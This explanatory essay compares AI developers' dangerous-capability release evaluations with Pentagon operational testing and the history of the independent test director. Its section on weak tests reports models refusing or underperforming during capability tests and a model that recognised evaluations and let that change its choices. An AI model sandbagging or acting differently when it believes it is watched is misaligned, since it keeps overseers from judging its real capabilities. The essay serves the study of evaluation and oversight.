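# Who should run the tests that decide whether an AI model with dangerous capabilities is released?

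## What a release test decides and who can do each part

Before a company releases a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, its staff usually test whether the model could cause mass harm or help someone cause it. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check for specified abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. Several developers have written safety policies that make release depend on the results. Such a policy creates a release gate, a rule that a model may not be released or put into wider use until someone has run certain tests and judged the results.

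According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), these company policies all use tests that look for capabilities the company has named in advance, and the results "inform follow-on decisions". That wording leaves open how the results affect a release. A person has to decide what a score means before it can hold up a release.

### How a score becomes a decision

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a system card with each release, a long document that reports the tests and the company's conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in September in two forms. Fable is for everyone, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted users. One of the biology tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images from the biosecurity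 group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks that required it to plan, from start to finish, how to acquire a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic counted anything above 0.80 on these tasks as notable. The model did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, meeting all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten.

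The threshold is the level of capability at which the gate calls for safeguards, delay or refusal, and it is separate from these marks. Anthropic defines its thresholds in words. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Nobody can determine that from a multiple-choice score. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and chose to treat Mythos 5.1 as though it had. That choice came with real-time filters on requests, controls on who gets an exemption from them, and security against theft of the model.

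The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and the test is whether the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not. Part of the evidence came from experts who rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. No expert in these exercises has yet given any model a 4.

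When ratings vary that widely, whoever judges them has a lot of discretion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the next version, released in November, also fell short of CB-2, but he called such assessments "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. This discretion has probably grown since Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in an earlier Claude system card, the revision put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

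Cyber security tests come closer to the feared act. In one that Anthropic built, a model must exploit previously unknown flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) described a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. The company withheld the model from general release and gave it to vetted partners for defensive work.

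OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of hacking skill, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed and its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own framework. At that level, as the research firm Futurum Group explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a model with the right tools and access can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI added internal monitoring and other safeguards, and the public version will not build proof-of-concept attacks. Two companies therefore got alarming cyber results in the same year, and one withheld its model while the other released its model with restrictions. A developer has to act when its model crosses a threshold, but it must still decide how much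 to do.

### Weak models and weak tests

A model can score low because it lacks the ability or because the test failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. One obstacle is that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses can score as badly as one that does not know the answer. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5.1 and took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

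METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, wrote a template for company safety policies based on the European Union's code of practice for such models. The template includes state-of-the-art elicitation, so that testers do not underestimate a model, and safety margins (METR, 2025). The margins make sense because nobody can show that elicitation has revealed everything a model can do, and another week of prompting might have revealed more.

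A model may also act differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during audits of its behavior. It found evidence in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In a 2026 forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. The audits examined how the model behaves, not what it can do, but a model that held back on a capability test would score lower than it could.

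High scores can also be hard to interpret. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a manipulative influence campaign. The helpful-only version scored in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now do so well on the test that it no longer separates them, and because the targets were simulated people. That may well be right, but a developer and an outsider could judge such a result differently.

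A false clearance is a judgment that a model is below the threshold when it is not. A false alarm is the opposite mistake. Poor elicitation leads to false clearances because it can only make a model look less capable than it is. The two mistakes also harm different people. A false alarm delays the developer and reduces its sales, and it can inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic, for example, expects its cyber filters on Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless requests. A false clearance may do little harm to the developer at first but a great deal to the public.

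A developer's own testers therefore work under pressure towards one of the two errors, even if they are all honest, because testing involves many small choices about when to stop trying. Developers do not always give in to this pressure. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and it treats its models as having CB-1 capabilities without proof that they do. But an outsider who sees only a low score cannot tell how hard the testers tried, which is a large part of the case for bringing in outside testers.

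### Five jobs behind one gate

Bringing in someone else to do what, though? A gate takes five jobs: setting the threshold and the test plan, running the tests, judging the results, deciding on release, and publishing. "Who runs the evaluation?" is really a question about each of them, and the answers can differ. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's card and the summary that METR (2026) published of its own part give this division of labor:

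| Job | Who did it for Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Setting the threshold and test plan | Anthropic, in its own safety policy; outside groups such as SecureBio helped write some of the tests |
| Running the tests | Mostly Anthropic; METR ran a few on AI research ability, and outside experts took part in the biology and chemistry exercises |
| Judging the results | Anthropic; METR gave its own view on AI research ability |
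| Deciding on release | Anthropic, with input from outside evaluators |
| Publishing | Anthropic, in a system card that includes a text METR drafted and Anthropic could edit |

An outsider who does one part of a release test well may have no influence over another part. For example, an outside tester could apply a company's threshold faithfully and still have no say in where it is set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to two of the company's own thresholds, for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research.

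Running a test and judging its results are also separate jobs. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September for its effect on AI research, and noted that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular Anthropic threshold. Two months later, METR did assess compliance, for models that Anthropic had in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk was low, but concludes that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

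The gap between such judgments can be so narrow that the choice of judge settles the result. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold on automated research partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR later estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3.

At the leading developers in late 2026, internal teams run most of the tests, and outside evaluators take part on terms they agree with the developer. Anthropic stated in the introductory part of its September card that it ran the majority of evaluations in-house and that input from outside evaluators contributed to its launch decisions. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in that part of the November card for Mythos 5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated networks,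 and Anthropic reported the results beside its own. METR (2026) listed a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among its work in the first half of the year. Google DeepMind has committed to involving external parties "where required or appropriate". An analysis of its April 2026 policy, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The share of testing done by outsiders may be growing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and mentioned that the companies in a White House accord had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

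### The parts of independence

In that announcement, Anthropic defined an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. This definition covers organizational and financial independence, but an evaluator also needs independence in its information, its timetable and what it can say.

Independence of organization means that the people who want the model released cannot direct, replace or dismiss the evaluator. The evaluator can still belong to the same larger body as those people, as the Pentagon's test director belongs to the same department as the officials who buy the weapons. Independence of money means that the evaluator's income does not depend on pleasing the developer. Independence of information means that the evaluator can get the evidence it needs, not just what the developer selects. Independence of timetable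 means that it can start early enough and continue until it has an answer, whatever the launch date. Independence of speech means that it can publish its findings, including unwelcome ones, without the developer's permission. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can hardly tell a good investigation from a friendly one if they see only the verdict.

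METR's work on Mythos 5.1 had only some of these parts. METR is a separate organization, and Anthropic did not pay it for the evaluation, though AI companies have given it free use of their models for its research. METR depended heavily on Anthropic for information. Its assessment rested mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and material from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days of access for its own tests. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The same drafting and review terms applied in November, when METR (2026) reported on Mythos 5.2.

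For a deeper investigation that autumn, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data. They could freely state their broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The evaluators had more information but less freedom to share it. The two are probably linked, since an evaluator who sees only a model's answers has few company secrets to reveal.

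Anthropic had even wider powers over another METR review that October, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company could veto publication altogether. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That counts in Anthropic's favor, but the reviewers knew while writing that the company could block publication.

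## How the Pentagon separates developmental from operational testing

The US Department of Defense divides the five jobs of a gate among several offices, and it tests major weapons under two regimes. In developmental testing, the people building a weapon and the officials managing the work look for faults and check specifications while the weapon is still being developed. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops use the finished or nearly finished weapon under realistic conditions to learn whether it works for them. *What Happened to DT&E?* (Hutchison, 2014) traces the dividing line to a Pentagon memo of November 1983. The two officials who wrote it proposed that operational testing should mean field tests of production articles, and that all earlier testing should count as developmental. Two months before the memo, Congress had created the post of test director out of concern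 that testers who answer to a weapon's developers lose their objectivity.

### One truck, from prototype to full production

The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV) is an armored truck that replaces part of the Humvee fleet. The DoD Inspector General's *Army and Marine Corps Joint Light Tactical Vehicle* (2018), an audit of the program, put the planned purchase at 56,340 trucks and the lifetime cost at about $48 billion. A joint Army and Marine Corps program office managed the truck's development, and a deputy commandant of the Marine Corps set the requirements. A separate official, the milestone decision authority, decided whether the program could move to its next stage. The Pentagon's acquisition chief held that role until handing it to the Army in May 2016.

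For each requirement, the Pentagon sets a threshold (the minimum acceptable performance) and an objective (the performance it would like). The JLTV's reliability threshold was an average of 2,400 miles between operational mission failures, which are roughly breakdowns that would spoil a mission.

Oshkosh, AM General and Lockheed Martin competed to build the truck. In July 2012 the test director approved the program's test and evaluation master plan, which sets out the testing strategy, and a month later the acquisition chief let engineering development begin. DOT&E, the director's office, reported that each company would deliver 22 prototypes for a 14-month government test program. The Army Test and Evaluation Command later attacked the prototypes with mines, roadside bombs and rocket-propelled grenades to see how well they protected their crews.

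Troops tried the prototypes in November 2014, in a "limited user test" at Fort Stewart, Georgia. The Army command and its Marine Corps counterpart ran the test under a plan that the director had approved. Platoons with Oshkosh trucks accomplished 15 of 24 missions, compared with 13 for AM General and 12 for Lockheed Martin, according to DOT&E. The Oshkosh trucks averaged 7,051 miles between mission failures, compared with 526 and 1,271 for their rivals. The director's office also found that the crews of all the prototypes had poor visibility because of small rear windows and blind spots. In August 2015, after receiving the director's assessment, the acquisition chief approved a limited first run, called low-rate production, and the Army gave Oshkosh the contract.

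The production trucks differed from the prototypes. DOT&E reported in 2016 that Oshkosh had replaced some aluminum parts with steel and some composite armor with metal, and that the program planned a new engine. Around the same time, the Army delayed submitting its revised test plan until it had signed the production contract, hoping to spend less on testing. The director approved the plan 10 months late. According to the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's acquisition board had waived the rule requiring an approved plan before the decision to start production.

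Developmental testing of the production trucks began in January 2017. The Army command drove them at proving grounds in Maryland and Arizona, covering more than 96,000 miles with the first version alone, and took some to Alaska to test them in the cold. In its report for that year, *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV) Family of Vehicles (FoV)*, DOT&E said that both engine versions appeared to be meeting the 2,400-mile requirement.

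The operational test followed in California from February to April 2018. The Army command and the Marine test agency also ran this test, again under a plan the director had approved. One Marine unit and one Army unit used the trucks in mock operations lasting four to seven days. They accomplished 17 of 24 missions. Most of the failures came from combat losses, and only one came from the truck's reliability.

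The director's verdict was much less favorable than those numbers. DOT&E judged three of the four variants effective in combat, but not the one that carries anti-tank missiles, partly because crews found reloading slow and difficult. It judged every variant "not operationally suitable". The trucks did not meet their reliability requirement, mainly because of engine wiring, tires and brakes. Units could not maintain them without the contractor's field representatives. The manuals contained wrong instructions, and doors repeatedly failed to open.

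The proving grounds produced such different results partly because they tested the machine, whereas bad manuals and weak training only matter once soldiers have to maintain it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because troops had also driven the Oshkosh prototypes in 2014, when reliability was excellent. The design had changed since then, and the Army did not name its test unit until November 2017. The director's office had warned that choosing the unit so late would make it harder to train and equip the soldiers.

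The director reported to Congress in October 2018. The Army and Marine testers had reached the same conclusions, according to a Government Accountability Office assessment quoted by Defence Blog, and the Army's testers recommended a conditional release to full-rate production for most variants. Andrew Rodgers, who managed the Marine Corps side of the program, objected that the director's findings ignored a year of work on the problems, Seapower reported. The first trucks had already reached an Army brigade in mid-January 2019, according to Army Times' *The newly fielded Joint Light Tactical Vehicle is not operationally suitable* (2019).

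In April soldiers tried out upgrades that included larger rear windows, a forward-facing camera and a muffler. DOT&E's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)* records that the Army's acquisition executive approved full-rate production in May 2019, five months later than planned. The Marines ran a follow-on test that August. The executive was free to approve production even though every tester involved had found the truck unsuitable. The decision does not seem reckless, since the truck protected its crews and did most of its jobs, and a program can rewrite a manual after production has begun.

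The DoD Inspector General examined eight maintenance requirements and found that the truck had missed the threshold on some of them. Before the director had reported, the Marine official responsible accepted the results and chose not to have the truck changed to meet those requirements, in order to protect the program's cost and schedule.

### What the test director can and cannot do

The director's powers come mostly from four sections of federal law. Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* describes the office. The President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, and can remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director and staff are independent of the officials responsible for acquisition, and the director can take a concern straight to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. Section 139 also defines operational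 testing as a field test of a weapon "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether it is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The director may give advice on developmental testing but can have no other responsibility for it.

PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a copy of the section as amended in December 2025, also gives the director access to every record in the department that the director considers necessary. The director may send observers to watch the preparation and conduct of any operational test. One of the 2025 amendments newly requires the director to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. How much this duty conflicts with the director's independence will depend on how a Secretary interprets it.

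Section 4171 contains the gate itself. Under the U.S. Code, a major weapons program may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. The director has a part at both ends of that testing:

- Before it starts, the director must approve the plan in writing, including the expected funding. The director also decides how many units the program must buy for the test.
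- After it ends, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department cannot make its final production decision until the Secretary and the congressional defense committees have the report.

That report gives separate opinions on the weapon and on the adequacy of its testing, so the director can point out that a weapon did well in a poor test without having to claim that the weapon is bad. Congress must also receive the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments but may not edit the report. METR had less protection than this for its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1.

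The director cannot veto full production. The law requires the decision to wait for the director's report, but the milestone decision authority can then approve full production whatever the report concludes, as the Army did with the JLTV. The director can, however, stop a test from starting by refusing to approve the plan, which gives the director real leverage over a program with a schedule to keep.

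Operational test agencies, not the director, run most of the tests. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) makes these agencies, which include the Army command that tested the JLTV, responsible for planning and conducting them. The agencies must use a production-representative system, trained operators and realistic conditions, including the threats that the weapon is likely to face. DOT&E describes its own work as approving plans, observing tests, analyzing the data independently and reporting.

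Section 4171 also limits contractors' role in testing in three ways. The manufacturer's employees may not be involved in conducting the operational test, except to the extent that the Secretary plans for them to operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat. A contractor that helped develop, build or test the weapon may not be involved in setting the criteria for collecting data or judging performance, unless its only role was testing for the government. The director may hire such a contractor as an adviser only with a written finding that it will be impartial, which the Inspector General then reviews. Without the first limit, Oshkosh mechanics could have quietly kept the JLTVs running, and the test would not have revealed that the units could not do it alone.

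The operational test needs real production units, so some production has to come before it. Section 4231 of the U.S. Code limits this low-rate production to the minimum quantity needed to supply test articles, establish a production base and allow an orderly increase in output. Without a limit, the department could buy most of a fleet before anyone had tested it properly. The official who approves development sets the number, and the Secretary must explain to Congress any figure above 10 percent of the total. The section does not mention the director.

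Section 4172 of the U.S. Code covers live-fire testing, in which testers fire realistic munitions at a weapon configured for combat, or fire the weapon at realistic targets. This testing must also be complete before full-rate production, and early enough for engineers to correct the design. For these tests, the Secretary reports to Congress and may waive the full tests by certifying that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The director monitors the testing and, according to the office, approves the plans, including the alternative plans that accompany a waiver.

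### The two regimes compared

| | Developmental testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults and check specifications | Learn whether ordinary users can do their job with the weapon |
| Tester | Program office, contractor and government test centers | The service's operational test agency, with ordinary troops |
| Conditions | Laboratories and proving grounds, often with prototypes or components | Mock combat with production-representative weapons and a simulated enemy |
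| Timing | Throughout development, mainly before production | Chiefly after low-rate production starts and before full-rate production |
| What it catches | Design errors and missed specifications, while changes are cheaper | Poor training and manuals, awkward controls, upkeep that units cannot manage |
| What it misses | Problems that depend on real users and their surroundings | Rare failures, because there are few missions; faults that would have been cheap to fix earlier |

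In practice, developmental and operational testing are not completely separate. The same Army command ran the JLTV's proving-ground tests and its part of the operational test. The Department of Defense also tells operational testers to use data from contractor and developmental tests as much as they can, but they must first have a formal process for deciding whether those data are good enough to count.

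Hutchison, a former senior Pentagon official for developmental testing, thinks the department wrongly favors operational testing over developmental testing. Developmental testing typically makes up more than 80 percent of the testing in a program, he writes, yet in fiscal 2012 the Pentagon's central staff had $15.8 million to oversee it and $60.4 million to oversee operational testing. He thinks this has led programs to focus on passing the final test when they should be fixing the design before production starts. He is arguing for his own former office, but much of the argument seems right, because an independent final test cannot make up for careless testing earlier.

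The JLTV complicates his case a little, because finding a fault early is not enough unless someone with authority over the program also insists on repairing it. Troops reported poor visibility in 2014, and the problem remained in 2018 despite a change to improve the driver's view. Soldiers did not try the larger rear windows until 2019.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

"Threshold" has nearly opposite meanings in military testing and AI evaluation. A truck fails if it scores below its threshold, so its maker wants a high score, whereas an AI developer benefits when its model stays below the threshold. The Pentagon's rules guard against contractors making their products look better than they are, for example by lending expert mechanics or choosing easy conditions. In dangerous-capability evaluations, the main worry is weak elicitation, which makes a model look less capable than it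 is.

So copying the Pentagon's rules word for word could backfire. Excluding Oshkosh's staff from a test removes people who might inflate the result, but excluding an AI developer's engineers may remove the people who best know how to get a high score out of the model, and an outsider working alone might then wrongly clear it. It would make more sense to let the engineers help with elicitation but not judge whether the effort was good enough. The rule against contractors setting the criteria carries over much better, because whoever sets the criteria can make the test easier to pass, whether passing requires a high score or a low one.

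Developers don't always have this incentive, though. High scores also help sell models, and OpenAI published Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench. When a test measures whether a model's safeguards work, the developer, like a Pentagon contractor, wants a good result, and its staff could help produce one by testing only the attacks they already know how to block. The Pentagon's rule excluding contractors would suit these tests almost unchanged.

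A bigger difference is that the government buys weapons. Section 4171 restrains officials who are spending public money, but it does not regulate what Oshkosh may sell to a private customer. Those officials can write testing into a contract, order soldiers to take part and decline to buy more. Most AI models go to companies and the public, so a government can hold one back only if it has the power to restrict a private company's product or the company agrees. The comparison is much closer when a government agency buys a model for its own use.

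For the JLTV, the manufacturer, the program office, the requirements owner and the final decision-maker were four separate parties, although three were in the same department and wanted the truck. An AI developer usually fills all four roles. METR mostly reviewed evidence on Mythos 5.1, so its role was closer to the test director's than to a test agency's, but it had no legal right to Anthropic's records.

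Many AI tests resemble developmental testing. Automated coding tasks, checks on unfinished versions of a model and multiple-choice sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test are repeatable and help a developer track progress, but they show much less about what a person could do with the model. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks are more like a proving ground, with a realistic setting but no ordinary user.

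The closest thing to an operational test is a trial in which people of the kind the threshold describes attempt a realistic task with the model's help, while a comparison group works without it. Outsiders' attempts to break the safeguards of the version the company will release also come close, and they have something in common with live-fire testing. Anthropic's exercises with biologists and chemists tend toward operational testing. Its test of influence campaigns does not, because the targets were simulated people, and section 4171 does not count an assessment based exclusively on simulation as operational testing.

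Military testers can blow up a truck, but even the most realistic AI trial has to stop before the harm occurs, since evaluators cannot let a volunteer make and release a pathogen. Testing with "typical users" is also a problem. The Army wants to know how an ordinary soldier will fare, whereas an AI evaluator often has to worry about the most skilled and persistent person who might misuse the model. Trials with people who have basic technical training suit Anthropic's CB-1 threshold but would reveal little about CB-2, which concerns expert teams.

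A production-representative truck is the right version to test for every purpose, but testers need two versions of an AI model: the release version to judge the safeguards and a helpful-only version to judge the underlying ability.

The Pentagon no longer requires an initial operational test for all software. A law of December 2025, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, exempts new software programs, some related hardware and any other program that the Secretary designates. The director may not demand a particular test plan for these programs or approve one in advance, but gets unrestricted access to all the raw test data and evaluates each program throughout its life. This may suit products that change every few weeks, as many AI models do, but it removes the point at which an independent tester can delay a program. The Secretary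 must report to Congress by December 2028 on how well the new approach works.

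## How Congress made the operational tester independent

Congress created the post of test director in 1983, after the Pentagon had spent more than a decade trying to fix operational testing on its own. The Pentagon's first reforms took the tests away from the people developing the weapons. But officials and services that wanted the weapons still controlled the money for testing and the reports to Congress.

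### The 1970 panel and the service test agencies

In July 1969 the President and the Secretary of Defense appointed the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a group of outsiders, to review how the whole Defense Department worked. Its *Report to the President and the Secretary of Defense* (1970) found that each service had its own way of testing. In the Army, the developer in effect judged whether its own product was suitable for the troops. The Air Force left operational tests to the commands that would use the weapons, but those commands lacked the staff and facilities to test them well. The Navy already had an independent test organization that reported to the head of the service, but its independence did not guarantee good tests, because it relied on the judgment of experienced officers and produced little hard data.

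The panel was most concerned that nobody above the services was responsible for operational testing as a whole. The Pentagon had set up a small directorate for it in 1966, but the directorate had few resources, which later shrank. The panel thought it had had little or no influence. When the Deputy Secretary asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1968 to consider a small joint test agency, they replied that it was unnecessary. Test money also had no separate place in the budget, so it was easy to divert. The panel recommended a senior official for test policy, a separate budget category and a new agency to oversee testing.

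The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970) concluded that testers did best when they reported directly to the head of their service and were independent of both the developer and the user. It also warned that "considerable forces within the Services" resisted this arrangement.

David Packard, the Deputy Secretary, acted on much of this in 1971. Hutchison records that Packard told the services to make their operational test organizations "separate and distinct from the developing command" and created a test office for the whole department. But Packard put the new office under the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, then the department's chief acquisition official, and many people in the Pentagon saw a conflict of interest. In October 1977 the department moved responsibility for operational testing to its program analysis office. It couldn't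 work out how to divide the staff and money, and moved the responsibility back 13 months later.

### What Congress was told

By the early 1980s the services had separate test agencies that found faults, but their findings sometimes made little difference. Frank Conahan of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described such cases at a Senate hearing on June 23, 1983, while acknowledging that testing had improved since the early 1970s (Conahan, 1983, *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*). In 1982 the Navy's testers evaluated the F/A-18 as an attack aircraft, found its range inadequate, and recommended against approving it for service. That December the Navy recommended full production anyway, because it felt that the problems had been or would be corrected.

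Congress learned about test results partly from short summaries called Congressional Data Sheets. GAO had criticized these sheets in 1979 and 1980, and it reviewed 14 more for the 1983 hearing. The F/A-18 sheet left out the range problem. The sheet for the Tomahawk cruise missile overstated the accuracy of the conventional version and omitted the number of failed flights. GAO had selected the 14 sheets, so they do not show how common the omissions were, but Conahan gave five examples from Army and Navy programs. The errors he described made the weapons look better than they were. Anthropic's system cards have the same potential weakness, since the organization describing the test results also wants the product to go ahead.

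The other complaint was about money. In his opening statement at the same hearing, reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), Senator William Roth said that the Pentagon's testing director had no direct say over funds for operational tests and had to go through the Under Secretary responsible for buying weapons. Roth said that "a weapon system creates a momentum of its own", though he thought the desire to move fast had many benefits, provided that someone independent was checking.

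Poor funding and haste could ruin a test even when the testers were honest. The Air Force approved production of new electronics for the B-52 bomber in July 1979 but did not begin operational tests until June 1980, and it wanted them finished within a year. Few of the simulators of Soviet defenses that the tests needed were available, and some of those malfunctioned. The test manager told GAO that he could not be confident the system would work against those defenses. The Air Force deployed it and planned to make any necessary changes later.

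### The law and its opponents

In May 1982, Senator David Pryor of Arkansas had introduced a bill to create an independent director. Pryor recalled in the Congressional Record (1995) that Roth and Senators Nancy Kassebaum and Charles Grassley helped him write the version that passed. He compared the existing system to letting students set, supervise and mark their own exam, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* (2025), an essay defending the office.

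Pentagon leaders and the defense industry opposed the bill. So did John Tower, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*. POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group whose predecessor gave the press stories of failed tests in those years. Stimson attributes the opposition to a wish to control information about favored programs. Opponents also argued that a new office would add a layer of bureaucracy to a process that already took too long. The Pentagon said its existing policies dealt with GAO's complaints about simulators and targets.

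In *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Asman (1983) replied that an independent office would delay only weapons that did not work. This is overstated, because a thorough test takes time even if the weapon passes. Asman's stronger point was that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering was responsible for both developing and testing weapons.

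The Senate adopted Pryor's proposal on July 14, 1983, by 91 votes to 5, according to the roll-call database Voteview. The margin may overstate how strongly senators supported it. *A Bad Idea for Testing* (1983), a hostile editorial in Aviation Week, the industry's leading magazine, said Senate leaders had accepted the idea as a compromise to get the defense budget passed and save the MX nuclear missile. The proposal became law as part of the U.S. Congress' *Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1984* (1983), dated September 24.

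### What each protection was for

Congress fixed the problem with the data sheets by having the director report to it directly. A service could still disagree with the director, but it could no longer leave out the director's findings.

Two other provisions concern resources. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, which summarizes the director's section of the law, notes that the President's budget must state the office's expected spending separately and that the office must have enough professional staff. The separate statement means that nobody can quietly absorb the director's money into a weapons account, as the 1970 panel had feared, and that Congress can see a proposed cut. The staffing requirement addresses the problem with the 1966 directorate, which had too few resources to matter. But "enough" is a weak word, because an official who wants a smaller office can always say that fewer staff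 are enough. The budget statement also covers only the director's office. Program managers still have to pay for tests out of their development funds, as Acquisition Talk complained in 2019, so every test takes money from developing the weapon itself.

The remaining protections concern who holds the job, and their purpose must be partly inferred. Before 1983 the department's testing chief worked under the official whose weapons he tested. Congress made the director a presidential appointee subject to Senate confirmation, which raised the rank of the post and let senators question a candidate who seemed too close to the services or their contractors. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* also requires the President to choose the director "without regard to political affiliation" and solely on fitness for the job. This rule was presumably meant to keep the post from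 becoming a reward for loyalty and to make it harder to dismiss a bad test report as partisan. It would be hard to enforce, because a President can nearly always find a qualified member of his own party.

The President may remove the director at any time but must give both houses of Congress the reasons, so an administration cannot dismiss a director over an unwelcome report without having to explain the removal. Asman had called for a fixed term, but the law does not set one. The director's protection is therefore publicity, which works only if Congress cares enough to object.

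None of this helped while the post was empty. The department had no permanent director until April 1985.

### The Sergeant York

The Army wanted the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, to protect its armored units. Its history is useful because the program began before the law passed and continued afterward.

By 1983, the Army's own operational testers, who worked in an agency separate from the developer, had identified several limitations in the gun. One was susceptibility to electronic noise, a serious problem for a gun that finds its targets by radar. Conahan told the Senate that the data sheet for Congress completely ignored these findings. He also named the gun as one of several programs that the Army had pushed ahead despite major problems in tests.

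The new director reported in the first year that the gun was not "operationally effective", and the Secretary of Defense canceled it. Stimson credits the report with prompting that decision and cites a September 1985 Time article on the cancellation. The law did not require the Secretary to cancel the gun, and years of embarrassing newspaper stories about failed weapons tests had probably made the decision easier. But the bad news now came from an official the Army did not control, and Congress was entitled to hear it too.

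### The Bradley

The Bradley fighting vehicle, which carries infantry into battle, had aluminum armor. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who supervised weapons testing for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, suspected that a Soviet weapon would pierce the armor and set off the fuel and ammunition inside. He ordered a test in which troops would fire Soviet weapons at a Bradley loaded with fuel and ammunition.

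The night before, soldiers replaced the ammunition with cans of water, according to Stimson, which relies on Burton's memoir and press reports. In other tests, officials allowed the use of less effective enemy weapons or had the shots aimed away from anything that could burn. These tests still fired on real vehicles, and their data could be accurate. But firing on a Bradley filled with water could not show whether it would explode when carrying ammunition. A dangerous-capability evaluation with poor elicitation has much the same defect, because it removes the conditions under which the bad result could appear.

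The documents suggest that this dispute followed the 1983 law, though later accounts often present it as a cause of the law and Stimson describes the dispute first. GAO's complaint about the Bradley in June 1983 was that its data sheet left out its armor deficiencies and cramped interior. The index to the Congressional Record (1985) lists an item on infantry fighting vehicle test results under June 19, 1985, nearly two years after the law passed. The law requiring live-fire tests followed in 1986.

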